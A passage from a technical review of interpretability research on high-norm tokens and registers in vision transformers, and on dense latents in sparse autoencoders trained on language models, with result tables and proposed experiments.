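| "Value gating" | 86.3 | 52.2 | No clear outliers, but higher norms overall |

"Value gating" adds a learned constant vector to the attention output, just as the constant-output version of GPT-2 does. The name is misleading, because a true gate would multiply the output by a number that depends on the token and can fall to nearly zero. A head could then contribute almost nothing without needing an attention sink.

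The paper reports that registers gave the best performance, which is true on ImageNet, where they beat the attention bias by 0.1 points, but not on ADE20k, where the model without any remedy did best. The table gives one result per remedy and no error bars, so I wouldn't read much into differences this small.

The norms are more informative than the scores about what high-norm tokens are for. Registers removed the high-norm patches, but the attention bias didn't fully remove them. This favours the view that the tokens store something about the image as well as acting as a constant. If they only acted as a constant, the bias should replace them as well as a register does. A register should work better if they also store image information, because its contents can change from image to image while the bias stays the same.

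That is thin evidence, though, since the paper plots the norms for only three images. The difference could also have other causes. A register gives MLP neurons a token to fire at, which an attention bias doesn't. LLaMA-1B also kept its massive activations when it had an attention bias, even though its start-of-text token can't store information about the rest of the text, because the first token in that kind of model can't attend to later ones.

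The result also shows that a substitute for high-norm tokens can work in a finished model without preventing them from forming during training. Jiang and colleagues could replace the high-norm tokens of OpenCLIP Base with a fixed bias without losing accuracy, but the 7-billion-parameter model had a learned bias from the first step and still developed some high-norm patches. A bias may be enough for the task even if gradient descent finds another solution first.

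#### Large coordinates that remain with registers

Even with registers, the 7-billion-parameter model had outliers in a few coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates became very large in all patches and all images, although the norms stayed similar from patch to patch. They grew with depth, peaked in the output layer, and kept growing during training. They differ from the massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2, which occur at only a few tokens.

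These coordinates are the clearest case so far of something that is useful mainly during training. Penalising them while the model trained lowered performance, but removing them from the finished model made no significant difference. One possible reason is that a large constant coordinate changes how layer normalisation scales the others, which might help the optimiser without carrying any information. *DINOv3* doesn't test this.

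### Losses that apply to the whole image

Darcet and colleagues think networks reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. If so, the incentive would come from the loss. DeiT-III, CLIP and OpenCLIP apply the loss only to the [CLS] token, so overwriting a patch doesn't directly raise the loss. If the patch looks like its neighbours, overwriting it also removes little information, because the network can get the same content from them.

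This explains the preference for plain background better than the softmax. A head that only needs a sink could use any patch, but giving up a plain one loses the least information. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* similarly attributes the spread of object information into background patches to whole-image losses.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 also have a loss on individual patches, but it covers only part of the image, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea. In the DINOv3 recipe, half of the large crops have masked patches, and the masked share ranges from 10% to 50%. If that share is uniformly distributed, the loss applies to about 15% of all patches in the large crops. The network can still overwrite a visible patch of sky with little effect on the loss, as long as the surrounding sky is enough to predict a masked patch nearby.

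MAE fits the explanation well. It has no whole-image loss, and its encoder receives only about 49 of 196 patches, each of which helps to reconstruct the missing ones. MAE also has an extra token that it doesn't use for reconstruction. Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in that token in the Base or Large version, which is evidence against the rival explanation that it serves as a register. If it did, we would expect massive activations there, as in the DINOv2 models with registers. MAE Large does have one coordinate that is large in all tokens, much like the ones in DINOv3.

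DINO fits this explanation less well. Its loss applies only to the [CLS] token, so its training should favor overwriting patches more than DINOv2's does. DINO's small size may account for the mismatch, but the explanation would then have to include why size matters.

The obvious candidate is that larger models have more information about the image than the [CLS] token can hold. That isn't very convincing, because the [CLS] token also gets wider, from 768 numbers in Base to 1,536 in giant. If high-norm tokens held an overflow, the registers that replace them should add something to the [CLS] token. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on DINOv2 models with registers, and these are the ImageNet accuracies in per cent:

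| Input to the classifier | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and average patch | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| [CLS], average patch and registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
| Average patch and registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

Adding the registers lowered accuracy slightly in two models and raised it by 0.12 points in the third. At least for ImageNet, they contain no new information. They could still serve as working space in the middle of the network, which is closer to what Darcet and colleagues proposed, but a classifier on the final values can't test that.

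### Weights that amplify one direction

*SINDER* attributes the high norms of DINOv2 to weight matrices that stretch tokens in one direction, layer after layer. This would explain why depth matters. If each layer lengthened a token's component in that direction by 10%, the component would be 3.1 times as long after 12 layers, 9.8 times after 24 and 45 times after 40. Base, with 12 layers, would then fall well short of a tenfold norm, Large, with 24, would just about reach it, and giant, with 40, would far exceed it. This roughly matches the size curve of Darcet and colleagues.

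Actual norms jump at one MLP block instead, however, and both OpenCLIP Base and DINOv2 Base produce outliers with only 12 layers.

*SINDER* also describes the weights at the end of training, so it doesn't explain why training produced them. Capping the largest singular values of a trained DINOv2's weights weakens the high-norm tokens, but this only shows that these weights produce the tokens. The softmax explanation could explain why the weights developed. If heads benefit from a sink, gradient descent will strengthen whatever weights create one.

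The weight rescaling run in LLaMA-1B is the closest thing to a test during training. It cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 235 and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. But the median activation also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the largest was still more than 1,000 times the median, and attention remained concentrated. Weight size seems to affect how large the outliers become more than whether they exist, so much of their size may be an avoidable side effect of the training recipe, at least in that language model.

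### Position embeddings

*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang et al., 2024) attributes grid-like artefacts to position embeddings. These embeddings are the same for every image, so they can easily explain a pattern that stays in place when the image changes. High-norm tokens, however, mostly move with the image content, such as the sky or a wall.

The vertical stripes in the map of outlier positions for the official DINOv2 model are the best evidence that position embeddings matter at all. When the training code shrinks the map of embeddings from 16 columns to seven, the sampling points are about 2.3 columns apart. Some columns lie almost exactly on a sampling point, while others fall between two and, without smoothing, receive little gradient. Darcet and colleagues sent a uniform gradient back through this resizing step and got similar stripes.

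Since the high-norm tokens outlasted the stripes, this uneven training can't be what makes the model produce them.

### Features tracked during training

Recent work has started to track a ViT's features through training, but not yet its high-norm tokens. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria et al., 2026) trained a very small ViT (12 layers, width 192) on ImageNet labels for 300 epochs. It fitted sparse autoencoders to the [CLS] token at many combinations of layer and epoch, and checked where each dictionary entry was easiest to detect.

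Entries moved to earlier layers more often than to later ones, by up to about 2.5 layers on average, mostly early in training. The deeper layers settled first. Entries that respond mainly to one class made up 8% of active entries after the first epoch, 27% after epoch 100 and 33% at the end.

Most of the growth in class-specific entries thus took place in the first third of training. The giant DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens yet at that stage of its own training. This would fit with the network first learning global features and then storing them in high-norm tokens. But a tiny supervised model and a giant self-supervised one may follow very different schedules, and Järve and colleagues didn't examine patch tokens or norms, though they note that their method would also work on patch tokens.

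### Experiments that would separate the causes

The training runs above leave several gaps for vision models. These experiments would help to fill them:

- **Change only the loss.** Train the same Large ViT on the same images with a whole-image loss, a patch loss, or both. Comparing DINO with DINOv2 or MAE can't isolate the loss, because the models differ in several ways at once.
- **Train DINO at Large size.** If high-norm tokens appeared, DINO would no longer be an exception. If they didn't, size would be a poor explanation for its clean maps.
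- **Add an attention bias to a small ViT.** OpenCLIP Base has strong outliers and is cheap enough to train several times, which would show whether the leftover high-norm patches in the 7-billion-parameter model are typical.
- **Separate silence from a constant.** One ViT could have a learned key with a zero value, and another a true gate on each head. If both lost their high-norm tokens, heads would need a way to do nothing more than they need a constant to add.
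- **Limit the weights from the start.** Capping singular values or rescaling weights throughout training would show whether a ViT can reach the same accuracy without large norms.

Darcet and colleagues plotted only the norms over time, so we don't know whether the attention sinks or the high norms come first. The experiment that needs the least compute would measure both in saved checkpoints, if someone has them, without a new training run. If the softmax explanation is right, heads should start to favour certain patches before the norms of those patches become very large. If the norms rose first and the attention followed, the heads would more likely be using outliers that arose for some other reason. The checkpoints would also show when the register neurons begin to fire, and whether they are the same neurons from the start.

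## What changes when the high norms are moved to a separate token?

Moving the high norms from image tokens to a separate token, called a register, makes a large difference to some uses of a vision transformer and very little to others. In DINOv2, it raises object discovery scores on PASCAL VOC 2007 by 20 points or more, while ImageNet accuracy rises by less than one point. Researchers can train the model with registers from the start, add them to a finished model with some further training, or add them without further training.

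### Three ways to add registers

Darcet and colleagues add learned registers to the input and train the whole model with them. Four registers increase the model's computation by less than 2%, and 16 increase it by up to 6%. Most of the extra computation goes into repeating the pretraining from scratch. The registers also have to stay in the finished model. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that setting them to zero drastically reorganises the model's features.

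Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, avoid the full retraining with a method called PH-Reg, for "post hoc registers":

1. Make two copies of a finished ViT. Freeze one as the teacher, and add 16 randomly initialised registers to the other, the student.
2. Give the teacher ten versions of each image: the original and nine copies with random shifts of up to 15% of the image's length and random mirroring.
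3. Put the resulting patch vectors back where they belong in the original image and average them.
4. Train the student to produce these averages from the original image alone.

The averaging works because the artefacts don't move with the picture. If the image shifts by two patches, an artefact doesn't shift by the same amount, so it lands on a different part of the scene in each version. If a patch is an outlier in one version out of ten, the average keeps only a tenth of the outlier's vector. That reduction is enough when the vector has an ordinary length. But in the giant DINOv2, outlier vectors are ten times as long as the others, so the remaining tenth is still as long as an ordinary token's vector. Chen and colleagues used the Base model, so it is unclear how well the averaging would work on the giant one.

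The student updates only its registers, position embeddings, first linear map and last layer. Training takes 100 epochs on four GPUs and needs no labels.

Jiang and colleagues add a single token of zeros and move the activations of the register neurons to it while the model runs. The method changes no weights, but it requires first finding the register neurons in each model.

| | Trained registers | PH-Reg | Test-time register |
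|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | All | Registers, position embeddings, first linear map, last layer | None |
| Training | Full pretraining | 100 epochs on 4 GPUs | None |
| Usual number of registers | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Models tested | DeiT-III, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 | CLIP, OpenCLIP, DFN-CLIP, DINOv2 | CLIP, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 |

DFN-CLIP is a CLIP model trained on more strictly filtered data.

### Small gains with a trained classifier

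The next table gives linear probe results, first without and then with the remedy in each entry. The ADE20k score is mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The depth error is for indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset, and lower is better.

| Model and remedy | ImageNet (%) | ADE20k | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large, trained registers (Darcet and colleagues) | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 |
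| DeiT-III Base, trained registers (Darcet and colleagues) | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 |
| OpenCLIP Base, trained registers (Darcet and colleagues) | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 |
| DINOv2 Large, trained registers (Jiang and colleagues) | 86.3 → 86.7 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 0.387 → 0.382 |
| DINOv2 Large, test-time register (Jiang and colleagues) | 86.3 → 86.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 0.387 → 0.378 |
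| OpenCLIP Base, test-time register (Jiang and colleagues) | 77.4 → 77.5 | 40.2 → 40.3 | 0.603 → 0.595 |
| DINOv2 Base, PH-Reg (Chen and colleagues) | Not reported | 47.8 → 48.7 | 0.457 → 0.431 |
| OpenCLIP Base, PH-Reg (Chen and colleagues) | Not reported | 37.7 → 39.3 | 0.685 → 0.678 |

The studies used different training data and different heads, so scores are comparable only within a row or between rows with the same starting score. On DINOv2 Large, the test-time register improves segmentation as much as trained registers do, and improves depth estimation slightly more. Its effect is also easier to isolate, because a model trained with registers comes from a separate training run and its scores may differ for other reasons.

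None of the gains in segmentation is larger than about 1.6 points. That is roughly what we should expect if the remedies repair a few patches and leave the rest alone. In the giant DINOv2, 2.37% of tokens have high norms. Even if a segmentation model got all of those patches wrong before and all of them right afterwards, the share of correct patches would rise by only 2.4 points. (Mean IoU isn't the same as the share of correct patches, so this is only a rough guide.)

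Darcet and colleagues also checked the ordinary patches directly. A linear probe predicted their position with 66.3% accuracy in a model without registers and 65.8% in a model with four. The error in reconstructing their pixels was 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with four. So the high-norm tokens don't seem to degrade the patches around them. The register takes over the role of the high-norm tokens. On the aircraft dataset, a probe reached 73.3% accuracy from a high-norm patch and 71.1% from the single register that replaced it.

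There is even less to gain in classification, because the [CLS] token was never an outlier patch. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the public DINOv2 models with and without registers on ImageNet:

| DINOv2 model | No registers | Four registers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

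Registers help a little at every model size. The Small model gains more than the giant one, even though only the giant has a clear group of high-norm tokens at its output, so I doubt that removing high norms accounts for most of the gain. The extra tokens may be useful in themselves, or the second set of training runs may have gone slightly better. Moving the high norms to a separate token in an already trained DINOv2 Large left its ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 86.3%, which also suggests that the improvement comes from training.

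#### Segmentation from text with PH-Reg

Chen and colleagues report much larger gains in open-vocabulary segmentation, which labels each patch by comparing its vector with phrases such as "a dog". The average mean IoU over eight benchmarks is 13.8 for the ordinary output of CLIP Base and 41.9 for the PH-Reg version.

Most of this difference has little to do with registers, though. MaskCLIP, a known method that reads CLIP's value vectors from the last attention block, already gives 32.2. NACLIP, which also makes patches attend to their neighbours, gives 39.4. The teacher in PH-Reg uses NACLIP, so the student learns from features that are already good at this task. The student scores 2.4 points higher than NACLIP.

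Those 2.4 points are still an improvement, and the student runs without NACLIP's modified attention. But the gain combines the effects of the registers, the averaging over ten versions and the updated weights. Chen and colleagues tested students with no registers but report only how closely those students matched the averaged vectors, not how well they segmented images.

### Large gains in object discovery

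Object discovery is where the remedies matter most. These are the percentages of images in which LOST correctly locates an object:

| Model and remedy | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained registers (Darcet and colleagues) | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 |
| DeiT-III, trained registers (Darcet and colleagues) | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP, trained registers (Darcet and colleagues) | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |
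| DINOv2, trained registers (Jiang and colleagues) | 32.2 → 56.2 | 36.8 → 60.2 | 25.4 → 42.3 |
| DINOv2, test-time register (Jiang and colleagues) | 32.2 → 53.8 | 36.8 → 57.9 | 25.4 → 41.9 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register (Jiang and colleagues) | 30.8 → 30.9 | 35.9 → 35.9 | 23.4 → 23.6 |

On VOC 2007, the test-time register achieves 90% of the gain from trained registers (21.6 points out of 24.0). Jiang and colleagues tried the keys, queries and values of the last four layers and report the best score for each model. Choosing the best score inflates all the absolute numbers, but it applies equally to the models they compare.

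The same 2% of patches can lower the score by one point in segmentation and by 20 points in LOST because the two tasks use patches differently. A segmentation model labels each patch more or less separately, so a bad patch spoils its own label. In LOST, an outlier chosen as the starting patch can spoil the box for the whole image. A trained linear model can also learn to give little weight to coordinates where outliers are extreme, but LOST has no trained part that could compensate.

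OpenCLIP also has clear high-norm tokens, but registers don't improve its object discovery with LOST. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors, which have no visible artefacts for registers to remove. The slight drop with trained registers may just be variation between training runs, since adding a test-time register, which leaves the weights unchanged, causes no drop.

### Attention maps as object masks

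Jiang and colleagues also tested the attention maps by turning each last-layer map into a mask of object and background and comparing it with hand-drawn masks for 4,276 ImageNet images. Mean average precision measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels without fixing a threshold.

| Model | Mean IoU | Mean average precision | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, no registers | 38.3 | 80.6 | 87.6 |
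| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 38.9 | 81.1 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP, no registers | 34.7 | 79.2 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 40.0 | 82.1 | 74.2 |

OpenCLIP gains 5.3 points of mean IoU here, although the same remedy did not improve its object discovery. Attention depends on keys and queries, which do show the artefacts in this model. So the artefacts can harm a model in one task and not in another, depending on which vectors the method uses.

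The result for trained registers is harder to explain. Their attention maps look clean, but their mean IoU is 4.4 points lower than the plain model's, even though their pixel accuracy is 3.8 points higher. The two measures can move in opposite directions if the mean IoU counts only the object. (It can't be the average for object and background, because with 91.4% pixel accuracy that average would be at least 45.7%.) Suppose an object covers 10% of an image. A mask that covers the object and an equal area of background has an IoU of 50% and a pixel accuracy of 90%. A mask that covers only 40% of the object and no background has a lower IoU, 40%, but a higher accuracy, 94%.

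The model with trained registers may therefore attend to a smaller part of each object. A different threshold might close some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because mean average precision is also 1.6 points lower. Since this model was trained separately, we can't tell how much of the difference the registers cause. Still, a map without specks isn't necessarily a better object mask.

### Why one register is enough

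Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One was enough to remove the visible artefacts.

This makes sense if the registers mainly serve as attention sinks. Suppose a head has n sinks with the same logit s and the same value v, and let R be the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. What the sinks add to the output is

$$\frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s}+R}\,v=\frac{e^{s+\ln n}}{e^{s+\ln n}+R}\,v$$

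A single sink with a logit of s + ln n has exactly the same effect as n sinks with a logit of s each. To replace four sinks, its logit needs to be only 1.39 higher. This is consistent with the finding that spreading the activations over five test-time registers barely changes what they add to other tokens.

More registers can still help if they learn to do different things. In Darcet and colleagues' models, some registers attended to different objects in the scene, and one attended to the borders of the image. ImageNet accuracy improved with more registers. Segmentation and depth estimation seemed to have an optimal number of registers, but most of their improvement came from the first one.

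Chen and colleagues also found a large improvement from the first register. Their student matched the averaged vectors more closely as they added registers, and they used 16, although the gains from four to eight and from eight to 16 were marginal.

Test-time registers can't specialise in this way, because they only receive activations that the model already produces. Extra registers need training to provide any benefit that depends on learning new content.

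### Vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the patch vectors of a ViT to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B and tested the model on eight standard benchmarks, which cover tasks including reading text in images, interpreting charts and answering general questions. The average score was 46.2 both with and without the register. The largest change was a 0.8-point gain on HallusionBench, which tests for false claims about images.

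They did not pass the register to the language model, which had learned to use patch vectors that included the outliers. If it had relied on global information stored in the outliers, removing them should have lowered the score. The other patches evidently provide enough information, at least for these benchmarks.

The register did change the language model's attention. Without it, outlier tokens from the image encoder also drew attention in the language model and left specks in its attention maps. Adding the register made the maps show more clearly which part of the image the answer drew on. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model attended to the wrong person when asked about the man closest to the camera. Clearer maps are useful for diagnosing errors, but Jiang and colleagues support the improvement with example images and did not measure it.

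*YARD* (2026) uses test-time registers as a deliberately degraded view of the image that keeps its coarse content but lacks fine local detail. The method contrasts the language model's predictions given the full image with those given the degraded view, to reduce hallucinations (claims about things that aren't in the image).

### Covering misleading text

High norms can also be useful inside the image, because they overwrite what a patch contains. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks. If someone writes "truck" over a photograph of a dog, the model may classify it as a truck. Jiang and colleagues tested this use of high norms on RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 photographs with misleading text. They used text-recognition software to find the largest area of text in each photograph, then moved the high norms onto those patches.

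| CLIP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.5% |
| Text area filled with its average colour | 7.6% |
| High norms moved onto the text | 7.5% |

As a defence, this has no clear advantage over painting out the text, which is simpler and needs the same text-recognition step. The table also doesn't show whether either method affects accuracy on photographs without an attack.

The experiment is more useful as a test of how high norms affect a patch. Probes had found little local information in high-norm tokens, but they could have missed some. In this experiment, the text influences the model's answer almost as little as if it had never been in the image. The network therefore doesn't seem to move the content of these patches elsewhere before overwriting it. This hardly matters for plain sky, but if a high-norm token forms on a small object or a distant sign, the patch's content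 may be unavailable to any method that needs it.

### Problems that remain without high norms

A model without high-norm tokens can still have poor local features. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* measured how often the patch most similar to the [CLS] token lies inside the object's bounding box. Adding registers removed the high norms but slightly lowered this score, from 42.7% to 41.5% in a ViT trained on labels and from 39.8% to 37.6% in OpenCLIP. A ResNet, a convolutional network, scored 68.4%.

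The paper's remedy changes how the model forms its image summary during training. For each coordinate, it averages only the patches whose values are most stable under a smoothing filter. This raised the score to 55.1% in the ViT and 50.1% in CLIP, and it removed the high norms without any registers. So at least in these models, high norms may be one effect of the background bias, and registers would treat only that effect.

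DINOv3 is a stronger example, because it has registers and good features for segmentation but still does badly at object discovery. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin et al., 2026) tested it with TokenCut, which groups patches by the similarity of their last-layer keys. DINOv3 Base located an object in 42.5% of VOC 2007 images, far fewer than the original DINO did.

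They traced this to a few directions in the key vectors that form smooth patterns across the image even when the input is white noise. In DINOv3 Base, 2% of the directions account for 65% of the variation between patches in real photographs. Scaling these directions down without any training raised the score from 42.5% to 68.1%. Scaling down the same number of random directions gave 42.6%.

The patterns also have a different cause from the whole-image losses proposed to explain high-norm tokens. Lin and colleagues trained pairs of small ViTs that differed only in whether they had a patch loss. The patterns stayed strong to the last layer in models with the patch loss but became much weaker in models without it, which were also better at object discovery.

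According to *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026), prolonged self-supervised training can also make patch features worse while recognition of the whole image keeps improving. DINOv3 counters this with Gram anchoring, which uses an earlier checkpoint with better patch features as a teacher for later training.

Even the artefacts that registers remove don't always have high norms. Chen and colleagues found that the artefacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP generally had lower norms than the patches around them, which seems to contradict the high norms that other groups found in OpenCLIP Base. The difference may come from which vectors each group measured. Chen and colleagues' CLIP students output the value vectors of the last attention block, and high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP Base have unusually short value vectors. If Chen and colleagues also used value vectors for their norm maps,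 both findings could describe the same tokens.

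## Are always-active latents in sparse autoencoders artefacts of the autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to describe each token with a few rarely used dictionary entries, called latents, but some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The evidence on these dense latents comes mainly from language models, where a token is a word or part of a word instead of an image patch. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, suspected that some of them result from failed optimisation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argued that they reflect signals in the network itself. Both can be partly right, because a signal can be real while the number and arrangement of the latents representing it depend on the SAE.

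### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a token's residual stream vector x and rebuilds it as x̂ from a dictionary of learned directions:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each number in f is the activation of one latent. The latent's row in the encoder matrix determines when it is active, and its column in the decoder matrix is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ prevents negative activations. Three versions are common:

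- **ReLU** sets negative values to zero. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- **JumpReLU** sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold. The loss includes an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents and ignores how large their activations are.

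Sun, Stolfo and colleagues mostly studied SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model whose residual vectors have 2,304 coordinates. If 64 of 16,384 latents are active per token, the average latent is active on 0.39% of tokens, so a latent active on 40% of tokens is active about 100 times as often as average.

Dense latents are surprising because sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that any one token involves only a few of the many concepts a network can represent. A latent for chess or for French, for example, should be inactive on most text. Dense latents are also hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that automatically generated explanations predicted a latent's activations less well the more often it was active.

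Dense latents make up a larger share of each reconstruction than of the dictionary. The percentages that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues report for layer 25 imply a little over 100 dense latents, less than 1% of the total. Since each is active on more than 10% of tokens, an average of more than ten are active per token.

### The case for an artefact

Gao and colleagues looked at the densest latents in several SAEs that they had trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same ones kept coming back:

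| Latent | Share of tokens | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | About 40% | More strongly later in the text |
| Early position | About 35% | More strongly earlier in the text, except at the first token |
| First token | About 30% | Very strongly at the first token, weakly and without a clear pattern elsewhere |
| Repetition | About 20% | Mostly on repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves |

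The ten densest latents often included opposed latents, whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense latent of each pair never seemed to have a recognisable meaning. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these opposites were "symptoms of optimization failure", with the less dense latent cancelling mistaken activations of the denser one.

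The settings of the SAE can also produce dense latents. SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional vectors learned many dense latents when k, the number of latents allowed to be active on each token, was 512. The effect began at around k = 256. With so many active latents allowed, an SAE can reconstruct its input well by learning the directions along which the data vary most and using them on most tokens.

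Even at lower k, the usual objectives don't discourage individual dense latents. Smith and colleagues point out that the average L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' frequencies. A hundred latents each active on 0.5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one latent active on 50% and 99 that are never active. If a dense latent reduces the reconstruction error, training will keep it. TopK doesn't discourage dense latents either, because it fixes the number of active latents per token but not which ones they are.

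These arguments explain why an SAE can keep dense latents, but not why differently trained SAEs learned the same four in GPT-2 small. If those latents came from a failure of optimisation, they should vary more from run to run, unless something in the activations leads training to the same ones.

### Removing the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this by removing the directions behind the dense latents and training again. They used TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last of its 26 layers:

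1. Train an SAE on activations from a billion tokens of web text and find the latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens.
2. Remove from every activation vector the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents.
3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. For comparison, remove the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents from the original activations and train a third SAE.

The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original SAE, while the comparison SAE still had many. This held whether the SAEs had 16,384 or 32,768 latents. If SAEs produced dense latents from whatever data they received, the new SAE should have learned replacements in the remaining directions.

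The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the dense latents may account for much more of the variation between tokens than an equal number of ordinary latents. A stricter comparison would remove ordinary directions until the same amount of variation was gone. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that SAEs produce dense latents regardless of the data.

Training for longer didn't get rid of the dense latents either. Their number stabilised within about 100,000 steps. This counts against the idea that they are left over from unfinished training, but they could still be a side effect of the training objective, since that would also persist.

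The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that SAEs with different random starting weights learn nearly the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. The subspace therefore seems to come from the network, whereas the individual latents depend partly on the SAE's training run.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

To measure how often dense latents have an opposite, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

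$$s_i=\max_{j\ne i}\;\cos\!\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\!\big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\big)$$

If another latent has almost the opposite encoder and decoder vectors, with a cosine of −0.95 for both, the score is 0.90. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers checked the cosines separately and found that the high scores came from opposite pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

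There is a simple reason to expect pairs. Suppose the network stores a quantity t along one direction, and t can be positive or negative. A latent can't be negative, but two opposed latents can share the work:

$$t=\max(t,0)-\max(-t,0)$$

One latent covers the positive half of the line and the other covers the negative half. A single latent could cover the whole line by starting at one end, but this requires larger activations. If t is spread evenly between −5 and 5, a latent that starts at t = −5 has an average activation of 5. Two latents that start at t = 0 have an average total activation of 2.5, so an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations favours the pair.

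In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proved this intuition for data that vary along a single line. When the L1 penalty is weak, the best SAE uses one latent if more than half of the data points sit at the minimum value along that line. Otherwise it uses two opposed latents, one active above the median and the other below it, so neither is active on more than half of the tokens. That would explain why dense latents seem to be active on at most about 50% of tokens.

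The proof assumes an L1 penalty, which the SAEs trained by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues don't have. Under TopK or JumpReLU, a pair could still be better if most values of t are close to the median, because both latents can then stay at zero on many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

This explanation also competes with Gao and colleagues' conjecture. A latent can only cancel another's error if both are active on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that paired latents are never active together. That finding covers only most dense latents, so some of the pairs in GPT-2 small may be exceptions.

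If the pairs arise because latents can't have negative activations, they should disappear when negative activations are allowed. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, so one latent can represent both positive and negative sentiment. Dorrell cites Sun, Stolfo and colleagues as finding that dense pairs disappear in such an SAE. But the SAEs that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues describe in their paper use TopK and JumpReLU, so the claim still needs a direct test.

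*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also allows negative activations and found few latents that used both signs. In the middle of the language model Pythia-1B, 5 of 64 residual stream latents did, and in SmolLM3-3B at most one did. This would make sense if only a few signals in a network are two-sided, but the paper doesn't sort these latents by how often they are active.

### What do dense latents respond to?

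Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole text |
| Context-binding | The current topic of the text | Middle |
| Null-space | Directions with little direct effect on the next word | Last |
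| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Various |

The position latents are probably the easiest to accept as real. A model needs to track position at every token, for example to predict when a sentence will end. The paragraph latents also did not respond to extra line breaks inserted into the text, so they seem to track paragraphs rather than formatting. The densest latents in GPT-2 small track position too, so position latents are less likely to be an accident of one language model's training.

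Context-binding latents have no fixed meaning. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers steered it towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, and an AI judge decided which latent's topic the continuation matched. For 11 pairs, the judge found the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when it was shown passages from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. The direction apparently indicates which of the current topics is active, although it could also encode a more abstract property that is hard to name.

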